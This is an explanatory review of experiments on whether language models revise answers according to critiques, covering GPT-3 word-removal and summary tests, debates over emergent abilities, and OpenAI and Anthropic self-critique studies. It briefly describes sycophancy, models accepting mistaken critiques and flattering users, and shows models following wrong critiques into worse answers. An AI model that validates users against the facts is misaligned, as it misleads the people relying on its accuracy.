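# How well language models act on written critiques as they grow larger and are trained to reason

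## What using a critique means and how it is measured

A large language model can revise its answer when a user points out what is wrong with it. The model receives both the first answer and the user's comment as input, then writes a second version. The comment is called a *critique* and the second version a *refinement*. Requests for refinement are common, making up roughly one in ten of the about 159,000 ChatGPT queries analyzed in *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

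Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making models behave as people intend, also use critiques to train models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collect human critiques of a model's outputs, have a model rewrite the outputs accordingly, and train on the best rewrites. This method requires a model that can follow a critique. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) reported that among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could do so. Later experiments have retested this ability on other tasks and with much newer models.

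In an invented example, a model has to summarize a woman's request for advice and then revise the summary to follow a critique. The woman's sister borrowed 400 dollars in March, promised to return it by June, has not done so, and now wants another 300. The model's draft reads "My sister wants to borrow 300 dollars and I don't know whether to lend it." The critique reads "Mention that she still owes money from an earlier loan." A good refinement would be "My sister still owes me 400 dollars and wants to borrow 300 more, and I don't know whether to lend it." Real critiques tend to be messier. One from Scheurer and colleagues asks the model, in a single paragraph, to remove one word and add several facts, so a revision can satisfy only part of it.

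### Where a revision can fail

The model first has to understand the critique as a request to revise the draft. It might instead write a second critique, or paste the words "she still owes money from an earlier loan" onto the end of the draft, where it would be unclear who "she" is.

The model then has to locate the fault, which the critique above largely identifies. If the critique had been only "something important is missing", the model would have had to go back to the post and find the omission itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) vary how much detail the critique gives. They plant errors in good answers (for example, changing a database command to delete all users instead of only inactive ones) and write three critiques of each error. The most detailed explains how to fix the error, the next only points out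 the problem, and the least detailed states only that the answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues vary the amount of detail with a checklist. In *guided refinement* the model learns which points its draft failed to meet, and in *self-refinement* it is only asked to revise. In a setting between these, it learns some of the missed points and has to work out the rest.

A model that knows what is wrong may still be unable to fix it. To correct the summary, it only needs to read the post, find the 400 dollars and attach the debt to the right sister. In mathematics, the fix can require solving the whole problem. A model that cannot do a certain integral gains little from being told that its answer is wrong, however well it understands the critique. Skill at using feedback is then hard to distinguish from general ability, and much of the later argument is about how to separate them.

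Finally, the model should leave the rest intact. A refinement that adds the debt but drops the woman's question has followed the critique but damaged the summary. For their word-removal task, Scheurer and colleagues specified in the prompt that the text should lose the named word "but otherwise be unchanged". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well revisions of long research reports make the requested changes and preserve the rest. The *incorporation rate* is the share of requested points that the revision covers in full, and the *break rate* is the share of previously covered points on which the revision does worse than the draft. Suppose a report covers six of ten required points, and a critique names one of the missing four. If the revision adds that point but loses two others, its incorporation rate is 100% and its break rate is 33%, and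 the report now covers five points instead of six. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that the model had ignored the critique.

### Model size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A *dense* model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-3 is dense, so a single parameter count describes its size.

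Many of the largest recent models are *mixtures of experts*, whose size is given as two figures. Some layers of these models contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. *Total* parameters include every expert, while *active* parameters are those used for a given token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion total and about 13 billion active parameters. It runs two of its eight experts per token, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and fewer than 2 billion parameters are used for every token. Computation scales with the active count and memory with the total. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the amount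 of knowledge the model can store also scales with the total.

Any claim about a size threshold depends on whether size means total or active parameters. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model from 2026, with a trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. It is nearly six times as large as the biggest GPT-3 by total parameters, but less than a fifth as large by active parameters. Nobody has settled which count matters for following critiques. Total parameters probably matter more if the hard part is knowing the correct fact, and active parameters if it is the work done on each token.

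The same list gives the sizes of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as unknown because their developers do not publish them. Scheurer and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the sizes even for GPT-3. Evidence about size therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The clearest evidence comes from families of models that one developer trained on similar data at several sizes. Comparisons across families mix the effect of size with the effects of all the other differences between developers and years.

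### Pretraining, instruction tuning and reasoning training

*Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers publish every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and the stages that extend it took about 47 of the 56 days of training. This produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given a post, a draft and a critique, a plausible continuation might be an apology or more criticism rather than a revised draft. The layout of the prompt can steer the model towards a revision. Scheurer and colleagues end their prompt with "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, to make a summary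 the natural continuation.

*Instruction tuning* is further training that teaches a pretrained model to follow written requests, using many kinds of request paired with good responses. Developers usually add preference tuning, which rewards the model for the sort of output that people choose when they compare answers. A request to revise is an instruction, so this training should help a model understand critiques, though it should do less for a model that lacks the knowledge to write the fix. If people prefer answers that agree with them, preference tuning can also lead a model to accept mistaken critiques as readily as sound ones. This would be a form of *sycophancy*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when doing so sacrifices accuracy.

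*Reasoning training* teaches a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The main technique is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes training Ring-1T, a model with a trillion total parameters, first on long worked examples, then by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and finally in a round based on human preferences. A reasoning model may check and correct itself several times in its chain of thought, so its first draft can already be a revised one, with fewer easy faults for a critique to point out. Many reasoning models, including six of the fifteen in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), also have a setting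 for how much they reason, so one model can have several starting scores.

Instruction tuning and reasoning training overlap in practice. Olmo 3 has Instruct and Think versions, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the Instruct version was also trained on worked reasoning examples, because this improved its mathematics and code. A comparison of "instruction-tuned" and "reasoning" models is therefore a comparison of their entire training procedures.

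### Scores, gains and controls

*Base capability* is how well a model does the task with no feedback at all, and the score of its first draft is the usual measure. *Raw gain* is the score after feedback minus the score one compares it with, in percentage points. *Recovered share* divides the raw gain by the gain that was still possible:

recovered share = (after − before) / (100 − before)

Physics teachers have long used the same formula, called normalized gain, to compare classes that start a course at different levels. In an example from Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class that rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, or 34%.

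A second attempt may improve an answer even without a critique, because the model spends more computation and may notice a slip. A *no-feedback control* measures this improvement. The experimenter sends the same draft with the same request to revise, but withholds the critique or replaces it with an unrelated one. The unrelated critique is the stricter control because it also reproduces the effect of being criticised at all. The control's score can then be subtracted from the score of the revision made with the critique, in place of the first draft's score. Only this difference is due to the critique's content.

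Take two invented models, one that starts at 90% and one that starts at 20%.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 90% | 20% |
| Revised without the critique | 94% | 28% |
| Revised with the critique | 96% | 52% |
| Raw gain over the draft | 6 points | 32 points |
| Recovered share over the draft | 60% | 40% |
| Raw gain over the control | 2 points | 24 points |
| Recovered share over the control | 33% | 33% |

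The three measures compare the two models differently on the same revisions. The weak model's raw gain is five times the strong model's, but the strong model could have gained at most 10 points, even by following every critique perfectly. The strong model scores higher on recovered share over the draft, and the two score the same on recovered share over the control.

Recovered share is mostly noise for models that score near the ceiling. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the strong model's share over the control by 17 percentage points and the weak model's by 1.4. The size of a loss also depends heavily on the starting score. A model that falls from 90% to 75% has a recovered share of −150%, while one that starts at 20% cannot go below −25% even if it gets everything wrong. In education research, *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016)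 found that the measure favours groups with high starting scores and advised against using it. With language models, the questions a strong model fails are also probably the hardest ones, so correcting a third of them is a different achievement from correcting a third of a weak model's failures. Recovered share is still better than raw gain, provided the starting scores are reported with it.

A test's design can also produce gains even when the model doesn't use the feedback. In many experiments, the model retries only the questions it got wrong. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of being right on each try would rise from 20% to 36% by luck alone. On four-option questions, being told that an answer is wrong rules out one option, so a random guess among the other three is right a third of the time.

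Results also depend on whose draft the model revises. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, which fix the conversation in advance, from interactive ones, in which the model's answer affects what it sees next. Giving every model the same flawed draft and the same critique makes the comparison fair but somewhat artificial. If each model revises its own draft, as in ordinary use, weaker models receive more critiques, and those critiques address different faults.

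### What the experiments are meant to settle

Researchers can use these measures to test whether there was ever a *size threshold*, a parameter count below which models hardly use critiques and above which they do. Use of critiques might instead improve gradually with size, or jump only on one task under one scoring method. If there was a threshold, researchers can then test whether instruction tuning or reasoning training lowered it enough for a model with a few billion parameters to do what once took 175 billion.

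The remaining question is whether models act on *valid* critiques, which point out real faults, without also following *invalid* ones, which describe faults that aren't there. Suppose someone tells the model that the woman's sister has already repaid the 400 dollars. The post contradicts this, so the model should leave the summary unchanged. A model that followed every critique would get full marks on a test with only valid ones, so an experiment has to include both kinds and count how often the model follows each.

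## GPT-3, 2022: removing named words and rewriting summaries

The claim of a size threshold came from a preliminary check. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues wanted to train a model on revised outputs, a method they later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). They first needed a model that could revise text according to a critique, so they tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered on a small artificial task. They then used only the largest to rewrite real summaries.

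### The word-removal test

The task is to delete particular insults from a sentence. Each sentence contains the words "nice person" and between one and ten offensive words, drawn at random from a list of 25. The critique lists one, two or three of the offensive words for the model to remove. One example from Scheurer and colleagues is "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The prompt includes a statement that the text contains many offensive words, followed by an explanation that the ideal text would omit the word "jerk" and otherwise stay the same. The prompt ends with "You are", which the model should continue with "such a nice person and an idiot."

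A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. A model failed if it removed "idiot" as well as "jerk", or if it removed the right word but added a remark. In the printed example, the target lacks the comma that stood before "and an idiot", so a model that kept the comma, as the words "otherwise be unchanged" seem to require, would also fail.

Each model gave one answer per prompt and chose the most probable token at every step. The researchers generated 50 sentences for each number of offensive words. If they used separate prompts to remove one, two and three offensive words from every sentence that had enough of them, the test had 1,350 prompts, which fits the standard errors they report.

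This task avoids most of what makes a critique hard to follow. The critique names the insults to remove, so the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to understand the request and copy the rest of the sentence faithfully. All the models revise the same sentences. The experiment had no control without feedback, but it hardly needs one, because a model without the critique couldn't know which insults to remove, except in the one prompt in nine where the critique names every insult in the sentence.

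### Scores at four sizes

Scheurer and colleagues reported these scores in 2023:

| | About 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 35.8% |

The standard errors run from 0.3 percentage points for the smallest models to 1.3 for the largest. The scores in the 2022 paper differ from the ones here by at most 0.6 points. The model sizes are estimates from EleutherAI, an independent research group.

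Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the 175-billion-parameter models followed the critique more than a negligible share of the time, and dropped the others. That was a sensible way to pick a model for the next experiment, but it is much weaker evidence of a threshold, because the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one and they tested none in between. The same four scores could come from an ability that appears suddenly at 100 billion parameters or from one that improves steadily with size.

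The 6.7-billion-parameter model's score amounts to about 110 exact revisions out of 1,350, which a model that ignored the critique could hardly produce by chance. Whether the last step in size looks like a jump depends on the measure. GPT-3's score rose 6.5 percentage points between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and 30.3 points between 6.7 and 175 billion. But the score rose almost fivefold both times, although the first step made the model only five times larger and the second made it 26 times larger. In 2023, a group that included several of the same researchers had a 6.1-billion-parameter model use written critiques to repair programs.

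The largest model failed more than 60% of the time at a task that a few lines of code can do. Some models occasionally followed the critique and others hardly ever did, but none of the sizes tested did so reliably.

Instruction tuning did not help at the two larger sizes. The tuned version scored 2.2 points lower at 6.7 billion parameters and 2.7 points lower at 175 billion, though the second difference is small enough to be noise. This surprising result may be due to the prompt, which breaks off mid-sentence and so suits a model that only continues text. A plain request might have favoured the tuned models, but the test used only one wording.

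### Rewriting summaries

In the second experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had the 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model summarize 100 Reddit posts. Two of the researchers wrote critiques of the summaries, and the same model then produced 20 revisions of each summary. A separate program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an *embedding*) and selected the revision whose embedding was closest to that of the critique. The researchers reasoned that a critique often describes what the better text would contain.

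One post came from a woman who suspected that her boyfriend had lied about visiting an old flame. The draft summary was about whether she should ask her "committed" boyfriend if he had lied. According to the critique, the summary should drop the word "committed" and add that the suspected visit happened about four months into the relationship, that he had denied it once when both of them were drunk, that he had lied before, and that she was unsure about raising it again. The chosen revision dropped "committed" and included the denial, the earlier lies and the visit's timing, though it said only that the visit came early on, without mentioning the four months. When the model had to improve the same draft without a critique, it kept "committed" and added only that she was torn about asking.

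One of the researchers checked the 100 posts and found that the chosen revision incorporated at least one point of the critique 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the critique. This gap overstates the critique's effect, because the revisions made with it were also selected for their resemblance to the critique.

Two other researchers, who had not written critiques, ranked the summaries for quality. They preferred the chosen revision to the first draft 67% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues repeated the comparison with critiques from 31 paid annotators, on a separate set of 500 posts:

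| Preferred to the first draft | 2022, researchers' critiques | 2023, annotators' critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without the critique | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Revised with the critique, picked at random | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Revised with the critique, best one selected | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The random picks give the fairest comparison with the control. By that measure, the critique added about 10 points in 2022 and 4.5 points in 2023, though the 2023 gain is only about one and a half times its standard error. The control did much better in 2023. In the 2022 experiment, a model without a critique often returned an exact copy of its draft, which counts as a tie, so the control scored close to 50%.

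In the 2023 experiment, critiques had a clearer effect on the content of the revisions than on which summaries people preferred overall. Crowd workers judged that a randomly chosen revision by the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 fixed the main problem the critique raised 49.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model revised without the critique. Selecting a revision instead of choosing one at random raised the rate to 57.4%. Different kinds of critique may explain some of the difference between the 2022 and 2023 results. The 2022 critics were told to explain how to improve the summary, while the 2023 annotators could describe its main shortcoming in any way they liked.

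Acting on a critique could also damage the rest of a summary. In another post from the 2022 set, a woman felt uneasy about spending Mother's Day with her boyfriend's parents and asked whether it was too soon. According to the critique, the summary should have included two more facts: that the couple had not discussed a future together and that she couldn't be with her own mother. The chosen revision added both, so it gets full credit on a count of points taken up, but it dropped her question. A different revision of the same draft advised her to go, which a summary shouldn't do.

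Scheurer and colleagues also suggest that critiques help most when the draft is poor. When evaluators ranked the draft fourth out of five summaries, the revision made with the critique beat it 83% of the time, compared with 49% for the revision made without it. When they ranked the draft second, the figures were 7.8% and 31%. The idea is plausible, but the ranking method itself produces much of this pattern. Ties aside, only one summary can rank above a second-place draft, so most revisions must have lost to it. The revisions made without a critique probably did better against second-place drafts because so many of them were copies of the draft, and a copy counts as half a win.

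The summary results don't help establish a threshold, because both papers used only 175-billion-parameter models to revise summaries, a choice based on the word-removal scores. The papers don't show how a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have done on the boyfriend's summary, where a partial revision earns credit. The evidence for a threshold comes from the eight scores on the word-removal test.

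### Could the scoring have created the jump?

Those scores resemble a pattern that was attracting much attention at the time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

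Their argument starts from the fact that a model's average error in predicting the next token tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. The probability *p* that it gets any one token right therefore rises smoothly too. Suppose that a task requires *L* tokens and that the score is all or nothing. If the tokens are independent of each other, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

A number below one raised to a high power is very small unless the number is close to one. A slow improvement in *p* therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

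The word-removal test fits this description, since one wrong word in the revised sentence loses the whole point. As an illustration, suppose that every revision consists of 20 independent decisions about words. The GPT-3 scores then imply the following success rates for a single decision:

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied success per word |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 million | 1.2% | 80% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 82% |
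| 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 88% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 95% |

The right-hand column shows no threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues use an example formula in which the error per token falls as a power of model size. Three of the GPT-3 scores, from 1.3 billion parameters upward, lie almost exactly on one such curve, whatever number of words one assumes. The curve would put a 13-billion-parameter model at about 13% and a 70-billion-parameter model at about 29%, with no sudden change. It fits the other results poorly. The smallest GPT-3 scored 1.2%, when the curve would put it at about 0.2%, and the instruction-tuned models improve faster over the last step than over the one before. Three points can't establish a curve, but they do show that the scores are compatible with smooth progress.

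Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with the same four sizes of GPT-3. When they required every digit of a four- or five-digit answer to be right, the largest model seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. When they rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, the improvement became gradual. With a larger set of problems, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the task, were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and one that gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the correct option first.

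The paper also says that progress can look sudden because researchers test too few large models. The gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters is an example. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, but that others may be real. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent.

This last simplification matters for word removal. A model that begins to apologize instead of revising gets every later word wrong too. The sentences also vary widely in length, and a small model may have earned its few points on the shortest ones. Above all, the decisions aren't equally important, because most only copy a word from the draft while one or two make the requested change. A model could copy perfectly but never remove the named word, and it would get 95% of the words right and score zero on the test.

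For the same reason, token edit distance would be a bad replacement for exact match here. In a sentence with ten insults, an untouched copy of the draft differs from the target by about three words out of more than thirty, so a model that ignored the critique would still score well. It would be better to score separately whether the named words are gone and whether the rest of the sentence is intact. Exact match doesn't distinguish a small model that removes the words but garbles the rest, which is a copying problem, from one that copies the whole sentence with the insults left in, which is a failure to act on the critique.

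### Replies to the objection

Some researchers accept the mathematics but argue that the jumps still matter. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that 37 is of little use to them even if it earns partial credit. Boaz Barak makes a similar case in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023). An athlete's jump gets gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning are like the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin everything after it, and people often don't know in advance which steps a task contains.

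This reply is somewhat persuasive for critiques, because a user who asks for one correction wants that correction made and everything else left alone, and exact match measures this. It is less persuasive for the comma in the printed example, where a revision any reader would accept scores zero.

A smooth score would be valuable if researchers could use it to forecast when the strict score will rise, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump. Wei also answers the complaint about too few model sizes. He argues that even if testing more sizes would show a continuous curve, the curve would be flat for small models before it started to rise, and researchers couldn't predict the rise from the flat part. In the GPT-3 results, it would be hard to predict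 38.5% from the scores of 1.2% and 1.7%. The score of 8.2% in between makes the rise somewhat easier to predict, because it shows that the series isn't flat right up to the supposed threshold.

Other replies argue that some jumps remain when the score is changed. Wei shows BIG-Bench tasks on which several partial-credit measures rise sharply at the same model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. The models did no better than chance on two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems until their average error in predicting text fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. On the exam questions, the probability a model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point.

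The threshold that Du and colleagues found, however, is in prediction error rather than parameter count. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve, because a small model can reach a given error by training on more text. They note that LLaMA-13B, a later model with 13 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of the exam sets after training on more and better-filtered data. If following critiques works the same way, the size at which GPT-3 crossed any real threshold in 2022 would have depended on how OpenAI trained it, and a better-trained model could cross the same threshold at a much smaller size. This is only an analogy, because Du and colleagues did not test revision.

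Chance in training is a further complication. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that mostly could not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. Training a single model at each size would probably have shown a sudden breakthrough, well above the smallest size at which some models succeeded.

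Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset the upper layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and retrained them on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not caused it.

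Two recent surveys, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not others. Nobody has established whether it explains the word-removal result. To find out, researchers would need to score the individual GPT-3 outputs separately for removal and for copying, and test models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. They would also need more than one training run at each size, since the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 could have been an unlucky run.

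## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022: revising with and without a critique

In the GPT-3 experiments, the critiques came from people or from a fixed template. Two other experiments from 2022 tested models of several sizes on critiques that the models wrote themselves. As a control, the models in both experiments also revised their drafts without a critique, which researchers call *direct refinement*.

Self-written critiques give only indirect evidence about how large a model must be to act on a critique. A small model may revise poorly because it can't follow a critique or because the critique it wrote was useless. A large model may revise well without a critique because it already notices the faults it would have written down.

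### Summaries at OpenAI

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had models summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One story takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the model's draft described only a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", and its revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

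Scheurer and colleagues used only prompts to make GPT-3 revise its summaries, whereas Saunders and colleagues trained their models for every step, including revision. Paid labelers wrote summaries, critiques of model-written summaries, and a revised summary to go with each critique. The training set for this task had about 15,000 critiques and 14,000 revised summaries. The researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples, so the models also learned to revise without one (direct refinement). The models were also trained to predict whether a labeler would find any fault in a summary and whether a labeler would call a critique helpful.

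In the test, each model wrote a summary, criticized it and revised it. Labelers then compared the revision with the draft. A model could keep its draft if it predicted that the revision was more likely than the draft to contain a fault.

The paper doesn't give the parameter counts of its five models. OpenAI had pretrained them on different data, so Saunders and colleagues ranked them by prediction error on the training task instead. The results can therefore show that refinement improves with capability, but not how many billion parameters a model needs before refinement starts to work.

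The larger models' refinements were clearly better than their drafts, both with and without a critique. Neither kind of refinement had much effect for the smaller models. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the draft, small models did exceptionally badly at revising with a critique. They may have been unable to follow critiques, but the critiques they used were also worse. Small models also failed to improve summaries without a critique, which suggests a more basic problem than difficulty following critiques.

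Whether the critique helped the larger models depended on how they chose it. A single critique picked at random gave no clear advantage over direct refinement. When the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, its refinements appeared to be better than direct ones. But writing several critiques takes extra computation, which the model could instead use to write more direct refinements. When it wrote eight of these and kept the one it rated least likely to contain a fault, the result was possibly better than any it wrote with critiques. Saunders and colleagues describe these results as somewhat noisy.

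The selection methods also favour direct refinement, because choosing among eight finished summaries can eliminate a bad revision. When the choice is among eight critiques, it happens before the model writes its single revision, so a bad revision can't be discarded.

In one of the printed examples, a randomly chosen critique changed the revision, but the critique that the model rated best of eight was redundant. The draft described a 1997 cricket tournament, naming the place and the three teams. The random critique noted that the format was missing, and the refinement explained the format. The top-rated critique asked for the winner, and the refinement added that Sri Lanka had won. The direct refinement, written without a critique, added exactly the same sentence.

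### Harmful answers at Anthropic

In *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues made the same comparison while developing a way to train models to avoid harmful answers. They started with models that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests. In one example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking.

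For each round of revision, the researchers drew one of 16 such pairs of requests at random. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so they put worked examples in the prompt.

For direct refinement, they asked for the rewrite without a critique. A separate model with 52 billion parameters, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers was less harmful, scored all the revisions. Revisions written after a critique generally scored as less harmful than direct ones when the models were small. The two kinds scored about the same for larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, although revisions written after a critique kept a slight advantage at every size. Bai and colleagues show these scores only in a plot and describe the difference for large models as not noticeable.

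Direct refinement in this experiment still included some feedback, because the request to rewrite told the model to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. In the wifi example, the critique added only an explanation of why hacking is harmful, which a capable model hardly needs. The scoring may also hide a difference, because Bai and colleagues warn that higher scores are less reliable. If the large models' revisions scored near the top, a small gap between them is hard to interpret.

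Bai and colleagues also found that the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, although its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique is reasonable, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. By the second revision, the answer includes a statement that stealing is illegal, but the third critique wrongly faults it for leaving this out. The fourth critique is that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children. The fourth revision then drops the statement that theft is illegal.

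Bai and colleagues kept the critique step anyway because they thought it might help the model uncover subtler harms and make its reasoning easier to inspect.

### How later authors read the two papers

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) draws a stronger conclusion from the two papers than either had reached. It cites both as showing that the largest models do better with direct refinement than with self-written critiques, and that models with fewer than roughly 50 billion parameters can't understand and act on a critique.

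Neither paper supports the figure of 50 billion parameters. Saunders and colleagues give no parameter counts, and in the experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the smaller models gained most from writing a critique first. The claim about direct refinement is partly right for Saunders and colleagues, whose larger models may have done best when they could choose among eight direct refinements, but Bai and colleagues found critiques slightly better at every size. A more accurate claim is that in 2022, a large model's own critique added little to what it could achieve by simply revising again.

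According to Akyürek and colleagues, the reason is that a larger model's answers are harder for it to criticize. In Saunders and colleagues' data, labelers found no fault in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. Even among summaries with a known fault, those by larger models were harder to criticize helpfully.

But the larger models were also better critics, and their critiques improved faster than the difficulty grew. When each model criticized its own summaries, the share of helpful critiques rose with scale. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, says that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. Harder drafts can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also had better critiques to work from. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such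 as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that it was a general law.

Another of their measurements suggests a different explanation. They compared two ways for a model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model predicted whether each summary had a fault. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the named fault was. The first method picked better summaries, and the gap was about the same at every model size. The models seemed to detect faults that their critiques didn't mention. A direct refinement could correct such a fault, but one that follows the critique might not.

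The critiques were also narrow. Labelers were told to raise one issue per critique, and the models learned from their critiques. In one printed example, the draft claimed that a story contained nothing about positive emotions. Each critique was a request to mention the narrator's feelings or his wife, and each led to a two-sentence refinement. The direct refinement was four sentences long and covered more of the story.

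The labelers' own judgements limit how far these results can be trusted. In a separate experiment with longer passages, they found faults in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could see eight model-written critiques. People who miss that many faults will also miss some of the improvements in a refinement.

### Critiques written by people

Human critiques are a more direct test of whether a model can use feedback. Saunders and colleagues collected thousands of them and found them substantially more helpful than the model's own. They trained their models to revise from human critiques but tested revision only with critiques the models wrote themselves.

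Akyürek and colleagues made the missing comparison on the same summarization data, using the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For direct refinement, they replaced the critique with "Improve the answer." They also trained a 770-million-parameter model to write critiques for GPT-3, first by having it imitate example critiques and then by using reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led to better revisions. A second task was to alphabetize a list of words, with critiques such as "The word mug is missing."

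| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Summaries: word overlap | Summaries: similarity of meaning | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer" | 54.3 | 0.09 | 65.9% |
| Small model, imitation only | 53.2 | 0.06 | 38.9% |
| Small model, after reinforcement learning | 55.1 | 0.10 | 66.1% |
| Reference critiques | 58.3 | 0.22 | 75.9% |

The reference critiques for the summaries are written by people, and those for the lists are correct. ROUGE-1 measures how much the wording of GPT-3's revision overlaps with that of a human-written summary, and BLEURT measures how similar the two are in meaning. Revisions based on human critiques scored highest on both measures. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring, because annotators supplied improved summaries along with their critiques, so a revision that follows the critique will tend to resemble the reference summary.

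The sorting task doesn't have this problem, since a list is either in order or not. GPT-3's first drafts were right about 64% of the time. Direct refinement added about 2 percentage points, and correct critiques added about 12. Correct critiques therefore closed 29% of the gap between direct refinement and a perfect score. GPT-3 still failed on about a quarter of the lists when it had correct critiques.

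On the same task, GPT-3's accuracy fell from about 64% to 21.6% when it criticized its own lists and then revised them. A version with instruction tuning fell only to 58.6%. One likely cause is that the model follows bad advice. In one example, the small imitation-trained model wrote that the word "melted" was in the wrong place in a correctly sorted list. GPT-3 moved it, and the list was no longer sorted. Correct critiques helped GPT-3 considerably, so its drop in accuracy with self-written critiques doesn't show that it was unable to use feedback.

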